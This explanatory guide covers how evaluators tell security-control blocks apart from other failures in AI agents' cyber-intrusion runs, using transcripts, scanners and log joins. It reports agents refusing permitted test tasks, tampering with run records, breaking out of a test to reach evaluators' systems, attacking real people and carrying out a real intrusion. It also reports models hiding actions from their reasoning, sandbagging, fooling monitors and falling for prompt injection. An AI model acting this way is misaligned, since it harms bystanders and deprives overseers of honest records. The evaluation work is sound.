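A transcript may lack the agent's reasoning because the developer withholds it. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), and it left both models out of its analysis of reasoning.

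Evaluators also need to store the transcript where the agent cannot change it. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own runs. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes an open-source package that builds these chains for agents. Its main limitation, according to the article, is that someone who deletes entries can rebuild the chain so that it looks intact. To detect that, an outside party has to store the entry count and the latest fingerprint at intervals. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, pointed to a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over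 five days and investigators could retrieve only some of its logs.

### Signs of causes other than a control

| Cause | Typical signs in the transcript | What separates it from a block |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | The agent tries a step before it has what the step needs, or repeats a failed step unchanged | The step would fail with every control off |
| Wrong target or credential | The address, account or password in the tool call differs from the one in an earlier output | The agent never tried the correct value |
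| Malformed command | A syntax error or a usage message, usually at once | The tool often sends nothing to the target |
| Tool crash or timeout | An error trace from the tool itself, or a duration equal to its time limit | The tool also fails against an undefended target |
| Full context window | A summary replaces earlier turns, and the agent then lacks a detail or gets it wrong | The detail is correct before the summary and wrong after it |
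| Spent budget | The transcript breaks off in mid-task with a limit message from the scaffold | The run would have ended there even if the last attempt had worked |
| Refusal | An apology or a policy warning in place of an attempt | The agent sends nothing to the target |
| Giving up | Long summaries, requests for help, fewer and fewer tool calls | Routes that the agent had found remain untried |
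| Fault in the range | Missing packages, or the same error with every tool and account | A legitimate user meets the same error |

When a control blocks an attempt, the transcript usually shows a well-formed command, a credential that has worked elsewhere, and a target that responded to the same kind of request a few minutes earlier. An earlier success is the most useful of these signs because it rules out several other causes of the failure.

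General lists of failure signs need adapting before evaluators use them on a defended network. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists "permission denied" errors and connection timeouts as signs of a problem with the test environment. That makes sense for a coding test, where nothing is supposed to block the agent. On a defended network, working controls produce the same messages, so a program that followed the list would record many real blocks as faults.

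Missing files are ambiguous. If a tool was never on the machine, the cause is the range's setup or the agent's own error. If the transcript shows the tool running at 13:40 and a "no such file" error for the same path at 13:55, antivirus software may have quarantined it in between.

Dubois and colleagues also mention agents that read only the first line of a longer error message. A Kerberos tool might print a general logon failure first and "clock skew too great" two lines below. An agent that stops at the first line will blame the password and spend its next twenty turns looking for another one, even though the full output points to a fault in the range.

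A time limit can make an agent look less skilled than it is. *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, compared two OpenAI models on a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex. But it ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, against 29% for the older model, often during slow work such as large installations or password cracking. The instructions never mentioned a time limit. On the tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points. None of the tasks involved a defended network, but intruders' tools can be slow too, so an evaluator who sees a password-cracking job stop after ten minutes should check the time limit before crediting a strong-password policy.

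Likewise, if a run ends because the agent has used up its token budget, we can't conclude anything about the controls the agent hadn't reached.

The effect of a full context window is harder to see, because the agent keeps working. Pilditch and colleagues counted eight times when the scaffold summarized the research agent's history. After four of these, the agent began a new phase of work within ten steps, though they caution that it might have changed direction anyway. Checking whether a specific detail, such as an account name, is the same before and after the summary gives firmer evidence than a change of direction.

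Faults in the test environment can produce long runs of failure that look like the result of a working defence. *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* describes how Transluce used Docent, its tool for searching transcripts, to find that agents on the InterCode benchmark were calling packages missing from the test environment. In another case, AISI misconfigured a cyber task and made it unsolvable. The model under test kept looking for a way around the problem, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A reader who did not know about the mistake would have seen a capable, persistent agent failing repeatedly, much as it might against a very good defence.

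### Refusals and resignations in 6,390 transcripts

In a 2025 study, AISI ran nine models ten times each on 71 cybersecurity tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right string, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. If the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

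In about 30% of the transcripts from a model that AISI code-named B4, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". These transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, a length that would normally suggest a determined effort. B4 usually entered the apology into the tool for submitting answers, so those refusals looked like tool calls with wrong answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, and that the results could not show whether it was able to solve those tasks.

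Other models started work and later stopped. A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer messages as a task went on, and the long messages coincided with gaps in their tool calls. Some were formal resignations, such as B2's announcement that it had explored every feasible step, which ended by thanking the user for taking part and saying goodbye. A1 blamed its lack of access to some program files. In a defended range, an agent might well blame a security control in a message like that, and the evaluator would then have to find the attempts behind the claim. If the agent tried a route only once and mistyped the command, its resignation is not evidence that the route was closed.

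The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from February 2024 to May 2025. Resignation was already becoming less common over that period. When AISI had another language model look for refusals and resignations in a selection of tasks, it found almost none in the newest model from each developer.

In tests that AISI published in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 was told to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Its safeguards were switched off, but it still refused in 64% of its rounds, 凤凰网科技 reports. AISI removed those rounds before calculating how often the model got out undetected. Counting them as failed escapes would have credited the sandboxes with stopping attempts that the model never made.

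### How evaluators search transcripts

Evaluators cannot read thousands of long transcripts in full, so they use scanners, which are automated searches for a particular pattern. Some match fixed text, while others pass the transcript to a language model with a question about it. Inspect Scout, an open-source library, runs both types and stores the results.

Dubois and colleagues, who work at AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and several other organisations, set out a procedure in seven steps:

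1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Collect the transcripts in a database, with details such as the model, the task and the score.
3. Explore them, by reading a sample and running simple searches.
4. Turn the general question into a precise one with signs that a scanner can detect.
5. Develop the scanner on a small set and refine it.
6. Validate it against labels from people.
7. Use the results, for example to repeat faulty runs or to test a hypothesis.

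In the worked example, the second step removes incomplete runs. Evaluators of a defended network should keep those runs in a separate group, because a control may have cut them short.

The same example shows why keyword searches can miss refusals. Scores on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the failed attempts, they found agents that called key steps too dangerous or stopped halfway. They then searched the models' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading the results showed that models refused in many ways, especially across generations, and that some clear refusals contained none of the three terms. An agent can also refuse without saying so, by drifting into irrelevant work. On an intrusion run, the same search would also return false alarms, because an agent may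 write "I was not able to connect" just to report a failed attempt.

The replacement was a language-model scanner that read whole transcripts and sorted them into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (some refusal but real progress), indirect refusal (avoiding the task without declining it) and critical refusal (never attempting it). On 400 samples labelled by a researcher, its F1 score for detecting refusals was 0.998. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The scanner chose the right category 99% of the time. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner model but give the score for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced it. Recognising a refusal is also easier than finding the step at which a long attack went wrong.

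After the validation, the researchers widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task and claim it is unsolvable. That definition is too broad for a test of defences, because it could also cover an agent that correctly says the task is unsolvable after finding every route blocked. Evaluators would need to separate agents that stop with routes still untried from agents that have tried them all.

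Fixed-text searches are still better for messages whose wording does not vary. One of Scout's example scanners searches only tool outputs for "command not found" and returns the command and the message where it occurred. In AISI's 2025 study, the language-model scan found almost nothing in the transcripts from model B5, one of the two newest models, but a keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of them. The scan covered only commentary, and more than three-quarters of B5's commentary messages were empty.

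How much text a scanner should read at once depends on what it is meant to find. AISI got more reliable results from scanning one message at a time than from scanning whole transcripts. Dubois and colleagues chose to scan whole transcripts for refusals because a model may refuse at first and comply later. They also advise asking the scanner to cite the messages it relies on, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

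Transect, which researchers at AISI and Meridian Labs released in October 2026, builds on Scout and puts the results of many scanners on one timeline. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use or when the scaffold condensed the history. Judged scanners use a language model to label what the agent was doing, using categories that the evaluators define in advance for each type of test. Each label links to its place in the transcript, so a reviewer of an intrusion run could see that the agent abandoned a server at turn 212 and that the scaffold had condensed its history at turn 210, then open both turns to check whether a password had disappeared from the history.

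The timeline is measured in turns, and consecutive turns may be a second or an hour apart, so matching them to a server's log requires the timestamps.

Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the research agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs. They point out that checking whether the labels are correct would require comparing them with something like expert labels. Only two outputs received the label for forming a hypothesis. Either the agent rarely formed hypotheses, or Claude missed some because it could give each output only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. By the same reasoning, an intrusion transcript with no "refusal" label may still contain a refusal.

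### How far to trust the agent's written reasoning

An agent's reasoning may not reliably explain why it dropped a line of attack, even though it is often the most direct account available. In AISI's July 2026 study of cheating, models that took actions outside the rules of a cyber task often wrote nothing about them in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write for each action, rarely wrote any for the action in question. Asking the models afterwards was no more reliable, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator who asks an agent after a run what stopped it should expect similarly unreliable answers.

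The reasoning in a transcript may rest on false premises. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

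Language models that review transcripts can be too willing to accept an agent's explanations. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* reports that when an agent gave a sophisticated justification for exploiting a flaw in its task, the monitoring model often accepted it. A model that scans for blocked attempts could just as easily accept an agent's claim that a firewall stopped it. One precaution is to run the scan again on only the tool calls and raw outputs, then compare the answers.

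Written reasoning is also becoming less complete. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One test used mathematics problems to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Deciding which of three servers to try next is much easier than solving such problems, so a model that can solve them this way may well choose a server without writing down its reasoning.

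Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, though doing so over tens of thousands of words is still difficult. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do it without them. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. So agents may explain less in one batch of runs than in a second simply because only the first batch's instructions mentioned monitoring.

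Much of this evidence concerns misconduct, which a model might have reason to leave out. But when an agent explains a failed logon, it is more likely to misdiagnose the cause than to hide it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning to carry out, and an intrusion that lasts many hours takes a lot of planning. The agent's reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. If the agent writes that it is avoiding a server because the server's security software might raise an alert, the evaluator can check whether the agent had seen any sign of that software and whether its next tool calls avoided the server.

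### Deliberate underperformance and suspicion of a test

An agent might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be a serious problem for tests of defences, because an agent that holds back makes every control look effective. AISI searched data from its past test runs, across many models and tasks, and found no overt signs of sandbagging, though it did find some soft refusals and some cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested. Covert sandbagging would be harder to rule out. In related experiments, AISI's detection methods worked less well on a larger model and a harder task, whether they used the model's text or its internal activity.

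Agents now suspect they are being tested so often that finding this suspicion in a run that stopped early does not show that it caused the stop. In one of AISI's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of rounds. To attribute a stop to the suspicion, the evaluator would need to see the agent connect it to a decision and then act on that decision.

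In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the model's internal state to look for a link between awareness of a test and the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Most outside evaluators cannot take such readings and have only the text to work from.

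An intrusion agent may find an administrator's password in an open folder, write that it looks like a trap and never use it. No control blocked the agent, and the logs contain no failed logon. If the password was real and the evaluators had left it there by accident, the agent gave up that route by its own choice. If defenders had planted it as a decoy to trigger an alert, the agent avoided a control, and the next route it chose is the one to check for a block.

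## Joining the transcript to the logs

Evaluators who find a failed command in a transcript and a block record in a server's log must still show that both came from the same action. Linking an attempt to the log entries it produced is called a join, a term borrowed from databases. The transcript and the logs rarely share an identifier, and nearly all log entries come from other activity. In one scenario of *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate intrusions, the attack lasted 97.5 minutes in a 75-hour recording and produced about 21 of the 409,500 log records.

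### The procedure

1. Normalise the clocks. Convert every timestamp to one time zone and correct it for the error of the clock that produced it.
2. Split the transcript into attempts.
3. Extract each attempt's identifiers, such as the process it started, the addresses it contacted and the account it used.
4. Find candidate log entries. Search the logs of every machine that the attempt could have touched, within a set time window.
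5. Score each candidate by how well its identifiers agree with those of the attempt.
6. Keep the attempts and log entries that have no match, in two separate lists.

Time zones can also cause trouble. The conference talk *Community ID* (2018) shows log entries for the same connection from two network monitoring programs, Zeek and Suricata. Zeek recorded the time as 1052146262.937361, the number of seconds since 1970, which is 14:51 UTC. Suricata recorded 07:51, evidently in local time. A search for entries within five minutes of either recorded time would miss the other entry.

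Tool calls and attempts don't always match one to one. A command that tries a password on six servers makes six attempts, and each can have a different outcome. A practical rule is to count a new attempt whenever the target, the credential or the method changes. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, found that investigators can often use the session files to trace a request through the agent's reasoning to the tool call and its result. But scheduled jobs can run without a preceding message, so evaluators have to add those attempts from the job history.

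A good match score accounts for how often an unrelated log entry would agree with the transcript by chance. Suppose the agent used the account "backup", and 1 in 50 unrelated entries on the file server also names that account. If nearly every entry from the agent's own action names it, a match on the account multiplies the odds that the entry is a true match by about 50. A match on a source address that 1 in 20 unrelated entries share would multiply the odds by another 20, or 1,000 in all, provided the account and address are independent. If "backup" only ever logs on from that address, matching the address as well adds no evidence.

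The join also has to be many-to-many. A refused NTLM logon can leave one entry on the server and another on the domain controller, and a control that limits its own reporting may write a single entry for several attempts.

Evaluators need the unmatched items later. An attempt with no log entry may have failed inside the tool, run into a control that doesn't log its actions, or gone unrecorded because of a gap in the logging. A block record with no matching attempt in the transcript may come from an ordinary user, or from a program that the agent started an hour earlier and never checked again.

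How strictly to match alerts to attack steps depends on the purpose. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested automated defenders on a range where simulated users and ordinary services also set off alerts. To avoid missed matches, it accepted more false ones, assigning most of the observed alerts to an attack step whatever had caused them. That is reasonable for giving a defender something to respond to, but in a test of controls, each false match can credit a control that did nothing.

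### Matching keys, from strongest to weakest

The strongest key for matching the transcript to the logs is a unique tag that the test harness, the software that runs the agent and the range, attaches to each tool call. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example log entry for one tool call, with separate identifiers for the event, the session and the step in the agent's plan, and a time in milliseconds. On the agent's machine, the harness can put the tag in the environment of the process it starts, and child processes normally inherit it. Tagging log entries on the target is harder, since a Windows entry for a failed logon has no field for such a tag. One workaround is to give each tool call its own source address or range of ports and record the assignments.

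*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an intrusion at Hugging Face by an autonomous agent from an OpenAI evaluation. The attack traffic carried no shared tag or anything else that identified OpenAI. Hugging Face was reconstructing the agent's actions while OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in the evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Evaluators who run both the agent and the range can avoid this problem by agreeing on the tags beforehand.

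The next key is the process identifier, together with the process's start time and parent process. The start time matters because operating systems reuse identifiers, so process 4312 may be one program in the morning and another in the afternoon. The parent shows whether the process descends from the agent's shell or from something that was already running. Some Windows logs write the identifier in hexadecimal, so a search for 4312 can miss a match recorded as 0x10d8.

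Process identifiers work only within one machine, but logon sessions can help connect one Windows machine to another. Windows gives each successful logon an ID, unique until the machine restarts, and labels the activity in that session with it. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *HADES*, measured how much linking sessions narrows the search. They staged a known attack plan in a small Windows domain and looked for links between its mail server and the other machines. After one day, a join on network connections would have produced 7,364 links and a join on logon events 479. Only four belonged to the attack. Logon events gave so many false links because the attacker had stolen a user's credentials and logged on from that user's own computer, so the attacker's logons and the user's involved the same account and the same two machines. A session on the second machine, however, originates from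 exactly one session on the first.

Matching activity by session ID can miss some of an intruder's actions or mix them with other users'. One remote logon may create several sessions. If an intruder reconnects to a remote desktop session that the real user left open, Windows records the intruder's activity under the user's old ID. Windows may also record commands sent through a web server under the system account's ID, 0x3e7, together with the activity of everyone else who uses that server. Liu and colleagues had to test each type of remote access to work out the corrections, because the source code and reference books didn't help. To link the domain controller's authentication records to the target's logon records, they used the logon GUID, a longer identifier that appears in both.

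A refused logon creates no new session, so this key cannot identify the refusal, but it can show that the process that sent the request was running in a session the agent had opened.

A network connection is identified by two addresses, two ports and a protocol, which different programs write in different formats and orders. *An update on Community ID* (Kreibich, 2019) describes a standard that turns these five parts into one short string, so an investigator can match logs by comparing strings. The calculation puts the numerically smaller address and port first, combines them with the other parts and an optional seed number, and computes a SHA-1 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the data. For a TCP connection between port 1234 on 10.0.0.1 and port 80 on 192.168.0.1, the result is `1:K4ienR4L7rjxkkNvuZGIZwbbphY=`.

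The calculation sorts the two ends of the connection, so it gives the same string whichever end a log calls the source. This removes the problem of reversed addresses in inbound Windows Firewall entries. Evaluators can also add the string to old records that contain all five parts, but some records are missing one. A failed-logon entry, for example, may give the client's address and port but not the server's port, which the evaluator has to infer from the service.

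A Community ID identifies a connection rather than an attempt, so if a tool sends three logon requests over one connection, all three share the same ID. If the agent's machine reuses a port an hour later, the new connection to the same service gets the old ID. The specification, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, uses timing to tell apart connections whose hashes collide, and the same check works for reused ports. The specification does not cover traffic nested inside other traffic, which is common with tunnels.

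Account and host names are weaker evidence of a match because many actions share them. An agent may try the same account on the same server forty times, and a legitimate job may use that account every night. The names also need standardising because the same account can appear as "backup", "CORP\backup" or "backup@corp.local", and some records contain only its security identifier, a long number.

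The weakest key is time alone. It is sometimes the only one left, especially after the agent has moved through another machine.

### One action through a relay

Suppose the agent controls an office computer and runs a program on it that relays traffic to machines the agent cannot reach directly. At 14:10 the agent uses the account "backup" to try to open a shared folder on a file server, and the server refuses the logon.

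| Where | What the records contain | What links them to the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool call 212, sent at 14:10:02.0 | |
| Agent's machine | Process 4312 connects from 10.0.0.5, port 50122, to the office computer | Tag, process and parent |
| Office computer, incoming | The relay program, process 2280, accepts the connection from port 50122 | Addresses and ports |
| Office computer, outgoing | Process 2280 connects from 10.0.1.15, port 61044, to the file server | The relay's process, and time |
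| File server | Failed logon for "backup" from 10.0.1.15, port 61044, at 14:10:02.6 | Addresses and ports |
| Domain controller | Failed password check for "backup" at 14:10:02.5 | Account and time |

The tag and process ID 4312 exist only on the agent's machine. On the office computer, process 2280 has carried all the agent's traffic since it started at 13:20, so its ID can link an event to the agent but not to a particular attempt. The logon session can't identify the attempt either because, as Liu and colleagues point out, activity through an implanted program stays in the session where that program runs and doesn't create a new one. The Community ID changes at the relay, which opens a new connection with a different address and port. Only the account, the target and the time can be matched from one end to the other, and the account can be matched only because the agent typed it into the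 command.

The least certain match is between the connections into and out of the office computer. If its logs show that process 2280 accepted one connection at 14:10:02.3 and opened another at 14:10:02.4, with no other traffic that second, the two almost certainly belong together. If the agent had six requests in progress, the order of the connections may not be enough to match them. Some relays also carry many requests inside a single long-lived connection, so no new incoming connection appears when the agent makes an attempt. The evaluator can then only compare the timing and size of the data on both sides. Evaluators can avoid much of this work by supplying a relay tool that logs which request led to which outgoing connection, although an agent may write its own.

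### AgentSight and the limits of tracing one machine

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates the join on the agent's own machine. The program uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the traffic between the agent and its model at the point where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts it, and it records kernel events such as programs starting, files opening and network connections.

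AgentSight links the two streams in three ways. It traces process ancestry, so it can tie a program to the agent even if the agent launched it through a shell and a script. It looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply from the model. It also checks whether text in the reply, such as a filename, appears in later system events. A second language model then reads the linked record and explains anything suspicious.

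In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the chain from the web page to the transfer. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks. Zheng and colleagues write that their signals "definitively" establish cause, but they report case studies and speed measurements and give no figure for how often the links are correct.

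In the relay example, AgentSight could tie tool call 212 to process 4312 and to its connection with the office computer. It would not record the relay's outgoing connection or the file server's reason for refusing the logon. Installing it on the Windows machines would not help, because its kernel recording requires Linux, according to the documentation for a later release (eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*). On Windows, some commands can read the session files that coding agents save, but a target server has no such files. Process ancestry also does not extend across the network. When an agent starts a program on a remote Windows machine, the new process's parent is usually a Windows service, not the agent's shell.

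Kernel tracing is still worthwhile on the agent's side. Evaluators who run the scaffold already have the transcript and don't need to intercept model traffic, but the transcript may not contain everything the agent's programs did. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents another eBPF tracer, notes that the agent software's own trace may miss activity from scripts written during a run and from child processes that continue in the background. A kernel record can explain log entries on the target that match no tool call.

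### Measuring clock errors

Kerberos allows clock differences of up to five minutes by default, so logons can work normally on a range whose timestamps differ by minutes. Evaluators can measure these differences with marker events, harmless log entries that the harness creates at known times. Each marker contains a unique string so that evaluators can identify it in the logs.

Suppose the harness sends a server a request to write a marker at time t1 and receives confirmation at time t2, both by the harness's clock. The server's log records the marker at time s. The server wrote the entry between t1 and t2, so its clock is ahead of the harness's by at least s − t2 and at most s − t1. If the harness sent the request at 14:00:00.0 and received confirmation at 14:00:00.4, and the log entry is timestamped 14:00:03.3, the server's clock is between 2.9 and 3.3 seconds fast. The best estimate is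 the midpoint, 3.1 seconds, with an error of at most 0.2 seconds, and a faster confirmation would narrow the range.

One measurement of a clock's error is not enough for a long run, because clocks drift. If a server's clock is 3.1 seconds fast at the start and 4.3 seconds fast twelve hours later, it gained about 0.1 seconds an hour, and a log entry from six hours in needs a correction of 3.7 seconds. This calculation assumes steady drift, but a virtual machine's clock can jump when someone restores the machine from a saved state or when it synchronises with another machine. Evaluators therefore need markers throughout the run and after every restore. Windows can also log changes to the system time as event 4616.

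### Reporting delays and batches

A log entry with an accurate timestamp may still take a while to reach the central console. If the console keeps the time of the event, evaluators only have to wait before exporting the data, so that they don't miss the end of the run. If it records the time of arrival, the delay makes every event look later than it was. Evaluators can use markers to find out which time the console records and how long entries take to arrive, but the markers have to follow the same route as the entries of interest. A marker in a general Windows log doesn't show how quickly an EDR sensor reports a blocked program.

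Repeated alerts can lead EDR software to isolate a machine, so only before and after the run should evaluators use markers that set off a control. While the agent is working, they should use only ordinary log entries as markers.

Batching is harder to correct than delay because it removes detail. Microsoft Defender has an hourly limit on attack surface reduction entries, and each entry has the time of the first occurrence in the hour. If a process triggers a rule at 14:05 and again at 14:50, the log may contain only one entry, timestamped 14:05. An evaluator who looks for entries timestamped within a minute of the second attempt will then find none. In the Defender test by Prinos and Brush, the median gaps between the attacker's actions and these entries were 8 to 24 minutes.

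Defender also has an optional feature that summarises repeated events over an hour. Microsoft's *Aggregated reporting in Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* lists what each type of summary contains. A summary of failed connections gives the program's name, the source address, and the remote address and port. It omits the process identifier, and without the local port an evaluator cannot calculate a Community ID. A summary of failed logons gives the account and the type of logon but not the computer that the request came from. An evaluator can use it to confirm that "backup" failed to log on six times in an hour, but needs the server's own log to match those failures to particular attempts.

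### How often a match is a coincidence

A wide time window allows for delays and clock errors, but it also lets in more unrelated records. If unrelated block records arrive on a machine at an average rate r, a window that extends a time w either side of an attempt will contain 2wr of them on average. If they arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance that the window contains none is exp(−2wr), and the chance that it contains at least one is

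1 − exp(−2wr).

At six unrelated records an hour, that is 18% for a window of one minute either side and 63% for five minutes.

These percentages are not the share of matches that are false. That share also depends on how many attempts a control really blocked. Suppose an agent makes 100 failed attempts on a server, of which a control blocked and logged 20, while the other 80 failed for different reasons. If the join finds all 20 real blocks, the results at six unrelated records an hour would be:

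| Window either side of the attempt | Chance of an unrelated record | False matches among the 80 | Share of matched attempts that a control really blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 2% | about 2 | 93% |
| 1 minute | 18% | about 14 | 58% |
| 5 minutes | 63% | about 51 | 28% |

With the widest window, an evaluator who trusted every match would credit the control with 71 blocks instead of 20. Good clock corrections help mainly by allowing a narrower window. After correction, the window can also be lopsided, since a block cannot come before the action that caused it. The formula still works with the window's total length in place of 2w.

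Matching on a second key, such as the account, helps as much as narrowing the time window. If only 1 in 20 unrelated records contains the account the agent used, the rate of possible false matches falls from six an hour to 0.3. The chance of a false match within five minutes either side falls from 63% to about 5%.

Real block records often don't arrive independently. A scheduled job that fails every ten minutes also produces six records an hour, but a window of five minutes either side will always contain one. A faulty program that writes 60 records in one minute and none for the rest of a ten-hour run would also average six an hour. Most attempts would then match nothing, but every attempt the agent made in that minute would have a false match. The agent can also cause records that look unrelated to it, for example by overloading a service so that other machines keep retrying their connections.

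Evaluators can avoid the assumption by recording the range's logs for several hours without the agent, while the same scheduled jobs and simulated users run. They then lay the times of the agent's attempts over this recording and run the join as usual. Every match is a coincidence, so the number of matches estimates how many false matches to expect in the real run.

A recording of normal activity also helps in interpreting the logs. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from OCR-APT, an earlier system that uses a language model to describe attacks from system logs. OCR-APT had no record of normal behaviour on the machines, and it described routine monitoring programs as reconnaissance by an intruder.

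### Telling "nothing happened" from "nothing was recorded"

When a search finds no block record near an attempt, the evaluator needs to know whether logging was working then. The simplest evidence is a heartbeat, an entry that each machine writes at regular intervals. If a domain controller writes one every minute and the entries from 14:08 to 14:12 are missing, the lack of a failed-logon record at 14:10 is very weak evidence that the attempt wasn't blocked.

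Short gaps in a log can fall between heartbeats, and a heartbeat shows only that some entries are getting through. The firewall's auditing might be off while heartbeats arrive every minute. Evaluators therefore also need the results of the harmless test they ran on each control before the attack, and evidence that nobody changed the logging settings afterwards. Windows numbers the entries in each log, which helps evaluators find short gaps. If a copy of the whole log goes from 50,211 to 50,215, three entries are missing. If the lowest number in the copy is higher than the number of a marker written at the start of the run, Windows has probably overwritten the early entries.

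*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) defines more exactly what an empty search can prove. It describes a system for AI agents that run large computer services. The system's records include counts of dropped entries, and each deployment has a declared profile listing which sources report, what they are known to miss and how far their clocks may disagree. A search counts as complete only if the signatures on the records are valid, the hash chain is unbroken, no sequence numbers are missing, the format of the records is known and the latest sequence number agrees with a checkpoint stored elsewhere. Otherwise, the system labels the result as truncated, tampered with or containing a gap.

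He and Yu prove that if a complete search returns nothing, the trusted instruments observed and accepted no matching event in the period searched. The event may still have happened somewhere the instruments do not monitor. Their prototype detected all 500 alterations they tried on stored records, but they tested it on web services, and ordinary Windows logs lack the signatures and declared blind spots.

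Evaluators can still keep a simpler coverage record for a Windows range. For each log and each stretch of the run, it shows whether the heartbeats arrived, whether any sequence numbers are missing, which types of event the machine was recording and how accurate its clock was. In the relay example, the evaluator might find no firewall block on the file server at 14:10. If the record shows complete logging with firewall auditing on, the evaluator can rule out any block that the server's firewall would have logged. If auditing was off, the search would also find no block, but the firewall could still be the cause. A separate firewall between the office computer and the server needs its own line in the record.

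## Rules for deciding what stopped an attempt

Two evaluators with the same joined records can disagree about what stopped an attempt. If an agent sends a wrong password and a firewall blocks the connection carrying it, one may credit the firewall and the other may attribute the failure to the wrong password. To avoid this, evaluators need to ask the same questions in the same order about every failed attempt.

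### Six questions in a fixed order

The evaluator first lists the controls that could have affected the attempt, then works through the questions for each one, starting with the control the action would have met first. Prinos and Brush automate this list with software that labels each attack step with its technique and attaches all the Defender policies meant to counter that technique. These policies are only candidates, since a listed policy may have done nothing.

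| Question | If the answer is no | If the records cannot answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attempt valid, so that it could have worked on an undefended machine? | The agent, the tools or the test environment, depending on what was wrong | Continue, but do not claim that a control prevented any progress |
| Did it reach the control? | Not this control; look for an earlier control, a tool failure or a network fault | Unresolved, unless a matching block record turns up |
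| Was the control enforcing its rules at that moment? | Not this control; try the next candidate | Unresolved |
| Does a block record match this action? | Not this control, if it normally writes a record and the logging was complete | Continue with indirect evidence |
| Does the agent's output fit that block? | Check the join again; if the conflict remains, unresolved | Continue with a lower grade of evidence |
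| Would the attempt have succeeded otherwise? | This control stopped the attempt, but name the other obstacle too | This control stopped the attempt; its effect on the run is unknown |

If every candidate is ruled out, the evaluator needs positive evidence for one of the other verdicts, such as a usage message or a crash report. Without such evidence, the evaluator leaves the failure unresolved and does not attribute it to the agent by default.

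An attempt is valid if the command is well formed, the tool works, the credential is right and the target is running. The simplest check is to try the same action on an "undefended" machine, which is the same machine with the controls under test switched off. *BypassGym* (2026), a benchmark for EDR products, requires a sample to run first on a machine without EDR. It also doesn't count an alert as a block.

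Software can check some of the conditions in advance. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes an attacking agent that chooses from 775 actions, each with declared requirements such as a minimum privilege level, a tool or an open port. The system compares these requirements with the known state of the network before the agent may act. The check does not cover file paths, so an action can pass and still be invalid.

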